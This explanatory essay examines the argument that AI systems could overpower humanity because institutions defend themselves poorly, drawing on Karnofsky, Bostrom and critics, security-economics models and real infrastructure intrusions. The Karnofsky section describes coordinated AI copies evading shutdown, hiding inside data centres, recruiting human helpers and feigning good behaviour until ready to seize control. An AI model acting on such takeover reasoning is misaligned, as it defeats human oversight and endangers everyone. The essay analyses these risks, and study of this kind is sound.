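# How far human institutions fall short of optimal defence against a coordinated adversary

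## The argument that humanity's defences are easy to beat

Proponents of the low-bar argument hold that hostile AI systems would need only an adequate plan to overpower humanity, because the governments, companies and armies that would have to stop them are slow, divided and poorly secured. The argument is only about whether AI systems could do this, and its proponents usually set aside the question of whether AI systems would ever try.

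### A dispute about planning

The argument is easiest to understand as a reply to sceptics who accept that machines may come to outthink people but doubt that this would give them much advantage. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman start from the fact that predictions get worse the further ahead they look. A sophisticated weather model beats a crude one over the next few days, but far enough ahead, neither does better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect much the same in business, war and politics, which involve large numbers of people who are hard to predict, and so "diminishing returns" to intelligence as plans reach further into the future. Taking over the world would be among the longest of plans, and might require setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone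 noticing.

As evidence that raw intellect counts for less in such work, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which the heads of firms with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. This seems weak support, because firms do not pick their leaders by test score and the comparison covers only humans. The underlying point about prediction is stronger, and others have made it independently. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, writes that beyond a certain time frame more computing power does not help, "because uncertainty dominates".

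A related objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast problems get harder as they grow. Many planning problems become so hard that no known method solves every large case exactly, and some critics conclude that even a very capable machine would outperform people only slightly. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives a good reply: these hardness results typically concern finding the best possible answer in the worst case, which practical agents rarely need to do. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is a textbook hard problem, yet programmers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that a planner may also find a way to avoid solving the problem at all. The Gwern essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who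 applies this to takeover by saying that the robots would merely need rules of thumb better than our own imperfect ones.

A *near-optimal plan* is close to the best that any planner could find with the same resources. An *adequate plan* is good enough to beat the defence it actually meets, however far it is from the best possible. Suppose the best possible attack rates 100 on some scale, and the existing defence stops everything below 30. A plan that rates 35 is far from optimal but would still succeed, even if nobody could reach 100 in practice.

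Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes much the same distinction when she asks how much "headroom" a task offers above human performance. Predicting chaotic systems such as the weather may offer little, while contests offer a lot because all that matters is beating the opponent. She cautions that opponents improve too. For example, astonishingly skilled AI prosecutors may face similarly skilled AI defence lawyers.

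The reply is weaker against Barak and Edelman, who claim that the world's unpredictability disrupts all long plans, including those that are merely adequate. Unpredictability also affects defenders, but probably less, because they stay in charge in many of the possible outcomes and the attacker succeeds in only a few.

A chance of failure hurts the attacker less if it can try again. The Gwern essay uses a chess example to illustrate how small advantages compound. On 2016 ratings, the program Komodo would have an expected score of about 94 per cent in each game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Komodo can lose a game and still win the match, but a plan with twenty steps that must all succeed would work less than three times in ten if each step had a 94 per cent chance of success. Much of the disagreement over the low-bar argument is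 about whether a takeover would be more like the match or the plan.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Institutions defend themselves far less well than they could.
2. An intelligent adversary can find the gaps and use them.
3. The adversary can combine the gaps into decisive power before the defenders recover.
4. AI systems could form such an adversary.

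If all four premises hold, AI systems could overpower humanity with plans that are far from optimal. The "could" in the first premise must refer to what institutions could do with the money, people and technology they already have. Otherwise the premise is trivial, because every defence falls short of some imaginary perfect one.

*Decisive power* is control that the rest of humanity can no longer reverse. It is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". A junta that holds a country for ten years and then falls did not have decisive power. A *coordinated adversary* is an attacker whose parts share one goal, exchange information and time their actions together. A police force that can cope with forty burglars who each choose their own night may not cope with the same forty if they pool their floor plans and all break in at the same minute.

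The most important distinction is between access, effect and control. *Access* is getting into a system, *effect* is causing harm through it, and *control* is keeping it against efforts to take it back. Someone who gets into a water company's network has access, and if they cut off a city's water for a day, they have had an effect. They would have control if they still ran the pumps a month later, even with the company's engineers and the police trying to remove them and somebody able to turn the valves by hand. Success at one is only limited evidence of success at the next.

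A break-in alone does not prove that humanity would lose, because people might still take back what the attacker had seized. An attack that killed everybody would be a partial exception, since nobody would be left to do so. But an attacker that still depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips would then have destroyed its own support.

### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the clearest version of the argument that doesn't assume superhuman intelligence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AI systems with human-like planning and research abilities coordinate, for whatever reason, to overthrow humanity. He uses "defeat" to mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

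Karnofsky's argument depends on how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will own enough hardware to run a great many copies. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of such a system by comparison with biology, and adapts them to an arrival date of about 2036. He assumes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train the system and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run one copy. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, or run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces and, by his estimate, 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

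He expects the number to grow. Copies with the skills of highly paid engineers or traders could earn money to rent more hardware, and could do research that lets more copies run on the hardware they have, until the AI population reaches billions.

These assumptions are for a simplified illustration, and the result is a ratio of two very uncertain quantities. Karnofsky says that Cotra's central estimates, which put both costs higher and the date later, would raise his figure. If each copy cost ten times as much to run and nothing else changed, the count would fall to about 30 million. That many skilled and coordinated workers would still outnumber the US armed forces by more than ten to one, so the argument holds even if the inputs are wrong by a fair amount. Coordination is a much weaker point, because Karnofsky assumes it and does not try to show it.

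Karnofsky thinks that the obvious defence, switching off the servers, would hinder the AI systems without stopping them. They might recruit human allies to rent property and machines for them, or work from inside a company's data centre while everything looked normal to its staff. Once they had a secure base, they could accumulate money, allies and weapons until they were ready to act openly. In the meantime most of them would behave well, much as a population on the edge of revolt avoids hopeless isolated attacks on its government.

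At this point he argues that defences are weak, but he offers little evidence. He says his "general impression" is that security holes are widespread and that competent people can find many of them, and he refers readers to a list of serious breaches, a list of quotations and, half-jokingly, a cartoon.

It is also unclear how much Karnofsky's main scenario depends on weak defences, since several hundred million skilled attackers might beat quite a good defence. Weak defences matter more in a second scenario, in which people deliberately keep human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers. Karnofsky describes this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single system would have to break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some helpers, earn money and grow. Its success would depend almost entirely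 on how good the defences were.

The strongest objection to the headcount argument is that defenders would have AI too. Barak and Edelman see the contest as one between AI systems with long-term goals and humans with their own AI tools, which might, for example, help people write software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments is little help if the AI systems on every side cooperate against people. They disagree mainly about whether the defenders' AI would stay on their side.

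### The versions with superhuman intelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers", abilities far beyond the human level in hacking, technology research, economic production, strategy, social manipulation and the improvement of AI itself. Such a system would devise plans that people could not imagine, and would avoid any that they might detect and stop. Weak defences would help it, but the argument depends little on them, because the system is so much more capable than anything opposing it.

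This makes Bostrom's version harder to test against the record of human institutions, and it invites objections that Karnofsky's avoids. Grace argues that human power comes mostly from societies and their accumulated knowledge. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and one entity somewhat cleverer than a person should not expect to match it alone. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies are already on the scale of a society. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may excel at hacking and research, but they doubt the superpower of strategy because elaborate long plans fail in a chaotic world. They also doubt the superpower of manipulation, remarking that being much more intelligent than a dog is not much help in persuading it to give up a bone.

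Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most emphatic recent case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its sixth chapter is called "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* covers questions such as how AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could be a threat from inside a computer. Like Bostrom, they are describing a system well beyond human ability. According to *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design new organisms and self-replicating factories. Astral Codex Ten notes that they present the book's story of how a takeover might go as one example, not a forecast.

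The reviewer answers that living things are too complex for anyone to design without slow experiments, however clever the designer. He also thinks chess is a misleading model for the contest. Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. A person losing to a chess program can also consult another copy of it. The point about experiments is a reason to doubt a one-week revolution in biology, but it mostly doesn't affect Karnofsky's version, which requires no leap beyond human ability. The point about resources applies to both, and Karnofsky tries to answer it with his growth story.

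### Robust and easy to beat

In the same essay, Karnofsky seems to contradict the idea that humanity's defences are easy to beat, calling human civilisation "pretty robust". He writes that it came through two world wars and a century of upheaval without seeming to come very close to collapse.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different threats. A society can withstand undirected shocks, such as earthquakes, and still have weak points that an intelligent enemy would target, changing its approach if the first attack failed. It can also be easy to damage but hard to subdue, if it guards its systems badly but repairs them well. Karnofsky fears an adversary with humanity's own basic abilities, including planning and invention, that can outnumber and out-resource humanity, and he sees very few candidates.

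The reconciliation somewhat weakens the argument, though. Intelligent enemies fought the world wars, and the losers did not lack planning or ambition. If civilisation's survival shows any robustness, it is also some evidence against the premise about decisive power. Proponents therefore have to explain what an AI adversary would have that earlier ones lacked. Karnofsky's answer is numbers and coordination.

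### What would count as evidence

The argument depends on all four premises, so its conclusion cannot be more probable than the least probable premise. The premises also require quite different evidence.

Evidence on whether institutions defend themselves worse than they could includes security tests that organisations commission against themselves, inquiries into real intrusions, and reviews of pandemic responses. The pandemic reviews are useful only where they compare what happened with what the same institution could have done with the resources it had, because a bad outcome alone may mean that the problem was hard.

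The best evidence for the claim that an intelligent adversary can exploit the gaps is what real attackers have done, especially whether they only gained access or went on to cause disruption or damage. Pandemics and blackouts are less direct evidence because nobody was directing them. They expose gaps, but they support the claim only if institutions that fail against accidents also tend to fail against enemies.

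Decisive power is the hardest to study because nobody has ever had it over all of humanity. The relevant evidence covers how far failures spread from one system to the next, how quickly societies recover from war and disaster, and how states, conquerors and terrorist groups fared when they tried to turn damage into lasting control.

Historical evidence is least useful for judging whether AI systems could form a coordinated adversary. That depends on what AI agents can do together, how reliably they keep to a shared goal and whether people notice, and the evidence has to come from the systems themselves.

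## What counts as falling short of the best defence

The claim that institutions defend themselves worse than they could needs a standard of comparison, and people often confuse three. *Perfect security* means that no attack ever causes a loss. The *best achievable defence* leaves the smallest loss possible with the resources available. A *sufficient defence* stops a particular attacker from reaching a particular goal.

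A supermarket that loses some stock to thieves every week does not have perfect security. It may still have the best defence it can afford, if no other way of spending its security budget would reduce the thefts. Its defence is also sufficient if the aim is only to stop shoplifters from taking over the company.

Almost everyone lacks perfect security, so a successful break-in is weak evidence of a bad defence. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, where its contents would be completely safe but nobody could use them.

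The *defence shortfall* is the extra loss an institution suffers because its defence is worse than the best its resources allow. Proponents of the low-bar argument need to show such a shortfall to support their claim that institutions could do better. To support their claim that an adversary could win decisive power, they need to show instead that defences are insufficient. A small country that spends its military budget perfectly has no shortfall but may still lose to a large neighbour, while a large country may waste half its budget and never meet an enemy able to conquer it.

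The size of the shortfall also depends on which resources count. A company might spend its security budget as well as anyone could, but have a budget far smaller than it could afford. The low-bar argument is about everything institutions could do with what they have, so underspending is part of the shortfall. But then the benefits of other spending have to count too. A hospital that moved its nursing budget into computer security would be harder to hack, but its patients would get much worse care.

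### The attacker–defender model

The usual way to calculate the best affordable defence is to treat attack and defence as a game with two moves. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, set out a family of such models for pipelines, borders and power grids. The defender first decides what to protect with a limited budget. The attacker sees the result and chooses whichever attack does the most damage. Knowing this, the defender picks the protection that makes the worst possible attack as mild as it can be. (Brown and colleagues call this order of moves "defender-attacker". In their "attacker-defender" version the attacker moves first, and the operators then run whatever is left as well as they can.)

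In their simplest example, a city has some number of guard teams for its subway stations, and terrorists have some number of attack teams. A guarded station is completely safe. The city's problem is then

min<sub>x</sub> max<sub>y</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> c<sub>k</sub>(1 − x<sub>k</sub>)y<sub>k</sub>

where c<sub>k</sub> is the value of station k, x<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the city guards it and 0 if not, and y<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the terrorists attack it and 0 if not. The terrorists choose y to make the total loss as large as possible, and the city chooses x to make that maximum as small as possible.

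The attacker in these models knows the whole system and makes no mistakes. Brown and colleagues think this assumption is prudent, because a less capable attacker can only do less harm. They also warn that random breakdowns are a poor guide to what an intelligent enemy would do. Their approach is sensible for planning a defence, but it estimates the worst possible harm rather than the harm to expect.

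### Three sites and one guard

Suppose three sites are worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and the defender can protect only one. A strike destroys the full value of an unprotected site but does no damage to the protected one.

| Site the defender protects | Loss from the best single strike | Average loss from one random strike | Loss if the attacker hits every unprotected site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 | 6 | 3.33 | 10 |
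| The 6 | 10 | 4.67 | 14 |
| The 4 | 10 | 5.33 | 16 |

Suppose a defender can protect only one of three targets, worth 10, 6 and 4, against a perfect attacker with one strike. The best defence is to protect the target worth 10, which limits the loss to 6. A defender who protects the target worth 4 instead loses 10, so the shortfall is 10 − 6 = 4.

As the low-bar argument suggests, a poor defence can make up for an attacker's lack of skill. An attacker who picks one of the three sites at random expects 5.33 points against the defender who protects the 4, almost as much as the 6 that a perfect attacker gets against the best defence. An attacker who avoids the guarded site but chooses at random between the other two expects 8.

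A measured shortfall is hard to interpret without some idea of what the attacker needs. Suppose that decisive power requires 18 of the 20 points. Even an attacker who can hit every unprotected site gets only 16 against the poor defence and 10 against the good one, and so fails against both. If decisive power required 12 points, that attacker would succeed against the poor defence and fail against the good one. If it required only 5, a single good strike would succeed even against the best defence the defender's resources allow, and the defender's problem would be a lack of resources, not incompetence.

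The example is much simpler than real infrastructure, where the value of one part depends on which others still work. Brown and colleagues tested their method on a hypothetical 69-line power grid that engineers use as a benchmark. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack caused unmet demand costing $915,023 an hour. The best defence reduced this to $421,028.

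Brown and colleagues compared the optimal plan with a natural rule of thumb: protect the four lines that the attacker would cut on an undefended grid, then place the other four protections as well as possible. The rule led to a loss of $538,192 an hour, almost 28 per cent above the lowest achievable loss. The optimal plan protected only two of those four lines. Still, the rule achieved about three-quarters of the optimal plan's improvement. Brown and colleagues expect a real planner to do worse, because someone who relies on this rule would probably not place the remaining protections optimally either.

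Researchers studying grid defence could not yet solve the full problem for a grid of realistic size. It seems unfair to blame an institution for missing a plan that nobody could have calculated at the time. It is fairer to compare its defence with the best plan that competent people could have found, and this makes many shortfalls smaller.

The best defence also depends on what the attacker can see. In a study of the border near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues estimated a 4 per cent chance of detecting an infiltrator without improvements. The larger of two packages of visible patrols, checkpoints and sensors raised this to 11 per cent. A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 per cent, although infiltrators would eventually learn about them.

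Secrecy helps in the three-site example as well. If the defender moves the guard unpredictably, spending 61 per cent of the time at the 10-point site, 36 per cent at the 6-point site and 3 per cent at the 4-point site, an attacker who cannot see the guard expects at most 3.9 points from any site. If the guard always stayed at the 10-point site, the same attacker could learn this and take 6 points.

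### Why sensible institutions leave gaps

Closing a gap can cost more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb's model shows how a company might decide when to stop. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra on security, and S(z, v) the chance that it succeeds after the company spends z. The potential loss L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. The net benefit of the spending is

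[v − S(z, v)]L − z

and the company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar buys less protection than the one before, so this point comes well before the risk has gone.

In one of their numerical examples, a company could lose $400,000 in a breach, and any attack would succeed without further spending on security. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v, which is 1 here, to S = v/(0.00001z + 1). The best amount to spend is $100,000, which still leaves an attack with a 50 per cent chance of success. Another $100,000 would lower that chance to a third, but it would reduce the expected loss by only about $67,000. A tester could therefore break into this company half the time even though its security budget was optimal.

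Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss the company would expect without extra security. In one of the families, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the company should not try. With the same potential loss and a similar productivity of spending, the company does best to spend nothing when the initial chance of a breach is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent.

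The well-known 37 per cent rule is not a general law. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to many more breach functions. *SECAdvisor* (2023) gives the condition that the breach function must be "log-convex", which roughly means that each further dollar never removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

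The rule can fail when a fixed sum would remove the risk entirely. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) shows that the best outlay in such cases can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss, and that the same can happen in examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Relaxing a technical smoothness condition lets it approach 100 per cent.

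More important for the low-bar argument, Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack fixed, whatever the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. The defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and a small change in the initial vulnerability can move that choice from spending nothing to going "all in". In a broad range of cases, a defender who follows Gordon and Loeb's model spends too little.

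Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They assume a company that cares only about average outcomes, which is unreasonable when one bad outcome could be ruinous. Their result explains well why an ordinary company leaves gaps, but it does not justify similar gaps in a national power grid.

### Costs that fall on others

Companies also tend to count only their own losses. Suppose a breach in the $400,000 example would cost customers and suppliers a further $1.2 million. On the same formula, the best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is $300,000, which would reduce an attack's chance of success to a quarter. The company has no selfish reason to spend more than $100,000, so the chance stays at a half.

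Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, calculate that counting the expected costs to others raises the best amount for a company to spend on security by at most 37 per cent of those costs. This can be a large sum if one company's failure would stop a whole industry. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), calls the resulting shortfall "rational underinvestment" and warns that companies in critical infrastructure may impose especially large costs on the rest of the economy.

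Customers usually can't see how good a company's security is, so they can't reliably reward better security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models companies that protect both themselves and their clients, and finds that they invest too little when clients cannot observe the spending. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security, or by making the companies pay for losses that would otherwise fall on clients.

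These arguments are some of the best theoretical support for the claim that institutions defend themselves worse than they could. They apply even if nobody is foolish, because every company can have the best defence from its own point of view while society as a whole falls far short of the best defence.

### Weakest links and best shots

How much one careless organisation endangers the rest depends on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases. In the *weakest-link* case, everyone's safety depends on the smallest contribution, as when each household on a low island builds the sea wall in front of its own land and the water comes in over the lowest stretch. In the *sum* case, safety depends on the total of all contributions, as when households fill sandbags for one shared wall. In the *best-shot* case, only the most successful effort counts,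 as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

Suppose five organisations make efforts of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2. Their joint protection is 2 in the weakest-link case, 38 in the sum case and 9 in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, such as a sea wall that households build in stretches, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch, so the careful households would do better to help the careless one. When efforts add up, each contributor is tempted to leave the work to others. When one success is enough, most of the group can safely do nothing, as long as someone acts.

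Shared computer networks are often close to the weakest-link case, because an intruder needs only one way in. Finding flaws in widely used software is closer to best-shot, because one researcher can find a flaw for everyone. Each user still has to install the repair, however.

Proponents of the low-bar argument mostly cite weak links. This is reasonable for judging whether an attacker can gain access, but may not be for judging whether it can gain decisive power. In the three-site example with a threshold of 18 points, the defender can deny the attacker victory by holding any one site, even the least valuable. If one surviving country or army could eventually undo a takeover, humanity's defence against losing control would be closer to best-shot, and a long list of badly defended institutions would be weak evidence about it. But an attacker who could first disable the strongest defenders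 would leave only weaker ones to try to undo the takeover.

### When both sides invest more

A shortfall may also grow or shrink as attackers and defenders get more money, people or computing power. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and the search for software flaws. In both models, when the two sides increase their investment together, the increase first helps the attacker and later the defender.

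A wall that covers half a border does little good because attackers can go round it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of their cost. They think it plausible that the defenders would have done better against the German invasion of 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

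Their model of software attacks starts with a fixed number of undiscovered flaws, N. Each side finds flaws at random in proportion to its effort, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, measured in the number of flaws each can expect to find, then the attacker ends up with an average of

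A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, as long as neither effort exceeds N. With ten flaws and an effort of 1 on each side, the answer is 0.9, because the two sides will probably find different flaws. It rises to 2.5 when each side has an effort of 5, then falls to 1.6 at 8 and to zero at 10, when the defender has found everything.

This may help settle an older disagreement about whether looking for flaws helps defenders. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers had probably not found the flaws that defenders were repairing, so the repairs made little difference. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that he may be right at low levels of effort, but expect his argument to fail once defenders find a large share of the flaws.

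The invasion model behaves in much the same way. In one example, a front has ten points where an attack might come, each with room for one unit of attackers, and attackers need twice the defenders' local strength to break through. The attacker concentrates its forces, while the defender has to spread out. With three units on each side, an average of 1.2 units gets through. With five on each side, none get through, because the defender can put half a unit at every point.

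Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop attacks there, and must be able to cover every point by spending enough. At lower spending, the attacker must have gaps to exploit. Finally, the attacker's overall success must depend on getting through somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, then 100 interceptors fired at 100 missiles let about 20 through, and 1,000 fired at 1,000 let through about 200. To do better at the same ratio, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Defence against swarms of drones could plausibly follow the more favourable pattern, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets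 in turn, but this is far from certain.

They expect AI to matter partly because it makes searching for flaws easier, which is like having both sides search harder. They call the short-term effect ambiguous. More searching may help attackers at first, but defenders benefit if automated tools tend to find the same flaws for everyone. In the long run, they expect defenders to gain if the tools can find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

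All of this assumes that defenders keep pace with attackers. If the attacker's effort in the ten-flaw example rises from 5 to 10 while the defender's stays the same, the number of usable flaws doubles from 2.5 to 5 and does not fall until the defender also invests more. An AI adversary would have this advantage if it had better tools than the defenders or if the defenders were slow to install repairs.

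## What major cyber intrusions show about critical systems

Real computer intrusions are a test of the low-bar argument, because investigators can often establish how the intruders got in, how long they stayed and what they did with their access.

### Intrusions for spying

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, including background checks on people who handle secrets. Intruders first got into its systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week. The agency learned of a breach about twenty months later, in March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team warned it that data was leaving its network. In April 2015 it discovered further breaches, which Federal News Network reports were probably by a different group. The intruders had reached 5.6 million fingerprints and files on 21.5 million people, according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight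 Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*.

After a year-long investigation, Republican staff of the House oversight committee concluded in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that "basic, required security controls" and a faster response to the first discovery could have delayed the theft and perhaps prevented it (quoted in FedSmith, 2016). The agency's inspector general had warned about its security for years (Washington Examiner, *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*). The report was partisan, and the committee's Democrats rejected at least parts of it, according to Robinson's *The final word on the OPM breach?* (2016).

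The 2023 theft of US officials' email is better evidence. A group that investigators link to the Chinese government got into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It could read some accounts for at least six weeks, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group used a stolen signing key, a kind of digital master key, which Microsoft had meant to retire two years earlier. Because of another flaw, the key could open almost any account on Microsoft's business email service.

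The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written their own alert, using logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the intrusion "preventable" and said it should never have occurred. The board also interviewed other large cloud companies and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked, so its verdict does not rest only on hindsight. This comparison comes close to measuring a defence shortfall directly, since Microsoft could surely have afforded the same controls.

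In the SolarWinds intrusion, spies reached their victims through a supplier, by hiding malicious code in updates to its network-management software. The US government concluded that the spies worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies where the spies had broken further into the network. The updates began going out in March 2020, but nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

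Two other Chinese campaigns, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, seem to have different purposes. Salt Typhoon collects intelligence from telephone and internet companies, largely by using known but unpatched flaws in their equipment. In December 2024 the White House said that at least nine American telecoms companies were among the victims, and officials could not promise that the intruders had gone. US and allied agencies said in August 2025 that the activity dated back to at least 2021. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, saw similar activity against telecoms companies in its 2025 cases, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

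Volt Typhoon is more worrying for the low-bar argument because the group appears to have been doing more than ordinary spying. Microsoft publicly described its campaign in May 2023. The following February, US agencies warned that the group had got into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier, often through weaknesses in internet-facing equipment. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. The group is not publicly known to have caused an outage, but a state may have good reasons to hold such access without using it.

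### Intrusions that caused disruption

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 29 April 2021 criminals entered its business network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company discovered the intrusion on 7 May, when it found a ransom note, and shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. The criminals are not known to have reached the equipment that ran the pipeline, so the company's response caused much of the disruption.

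Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments for much of the United States, had a similar weakness. Andrew Witty, the head of its parent company, told Congress that criminals got in on 12 February 2024 through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. The company discovered the intruders nine days later, when they locked its systems. For weeks, pharmacies and hospitals had trouble processing prescriptions and getting paid. The company paid a ransom of $22 million and still had to rebuild much of its technology.

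Attacks on industrial equipment have had smaller effects so far. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a small dam in western Norway and left it open for four hours, but nobody was hurt. According to Infosecurity, they got in through an internet-connected control panel with weak login details. Norway's security services later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 was much more ambitious. On a single cold day, the attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Every affected wind and solar site had a remote-access system that accepted logins from the internet with only a password, and much of the equipment inside still had its default passwords.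 The attackers damaged the devices through which the grid companies monitored and controlled the sites. The companies lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and panels went on producing electricity.

At the large heat plant, suspicious activity began between March and May, although investigators could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible for all of it. By December the attackers had enough access to send a data-destroying program to computers across the organisation. Security software detected the changes to files and stopped the program on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers tried a modified version the same day and failed again.

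CERT Polska later found that the attackers had also hit a smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they spent eleven days in the plant's network before stopping a steam turbine and a water treatment system. They locked staff out of the controllers with new passwords. At about 7.30 am, roughly half an hour after the turbine stopped, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10.10, but no customer lost heat or electricity.

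A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. But CERT Polska's analysis found that the national power system would have remained stable that day even if all 30 wind and solar farms had stopped generating. The minister's figure is close to the number of customers the large heat plant serves, so the attacks may instead have come close to cutting off heating, which would still have been dangerous in freezing weather.

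Investigators disagreed at first about who carried out the intrusion. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed a different group with moderate confidence. In July 2026, the intrusion was formally attributed to the Federal Security Service.

Iranian-affiliated attackers have targeted programmable logic controllers in the United States. These small industrial computers run pumps, valves and other machinery. The FBI and six other US agencies first warned about the attacks in April and updated their advice in July, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). From at least March, the attackers disrupted controllers in local government, water and energy organisations through devices that their owners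 had left exposed to the internet. They altered some programs so that safety shutdowns and alarms no longer worked, which could let equipment become unsafe without its operators knowing. The agencies learned of the disruption by working with victims, and report operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases".

### Access is common and control is rare

The table sorts these cases by access, effect and control.

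| Case | Access | Effect | Control against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US personnel agency | About 20 months before the first discovery | Exposure of 21.5 million people's files | None known |
| SolarWinds | About nine months, through a trusted supplier | Spying on agencies and companies | None known |
| Microsoft email | At least six weeks at 22 organisations | Theft of officials' email | None known |
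| Salt Typhoon | Years, across many telecoms companies | Spying on communications | Hard to remove, but not known to run the networks |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years in some organisations | No known outage | None known |
| Colonial Pipeline | About a week in the business network | Pipeline shut for about five days | None over the pipeline |
| Change Healthcare | Nine days before the systems locked | Weeks of disruption to medical payments | Held systems to ransom until the company rebuilt them |
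| Norwegian dam | Control panel | Valve open for four hours | At most a few hours |
| Polish wind and solar farms | At least three weeks at some sites | Grid companies lost contact, generation continued | Not sustained |
| Large Polish heat plant | Months | Attempted mass destruction of data largely failed | None known |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Eleven days | Turbine stopped briefly | A few hours at most |
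| Iranian-affiliated campaign | Exposed controllers in several sectors | Disruption and losses in a few cases | None known at scale |

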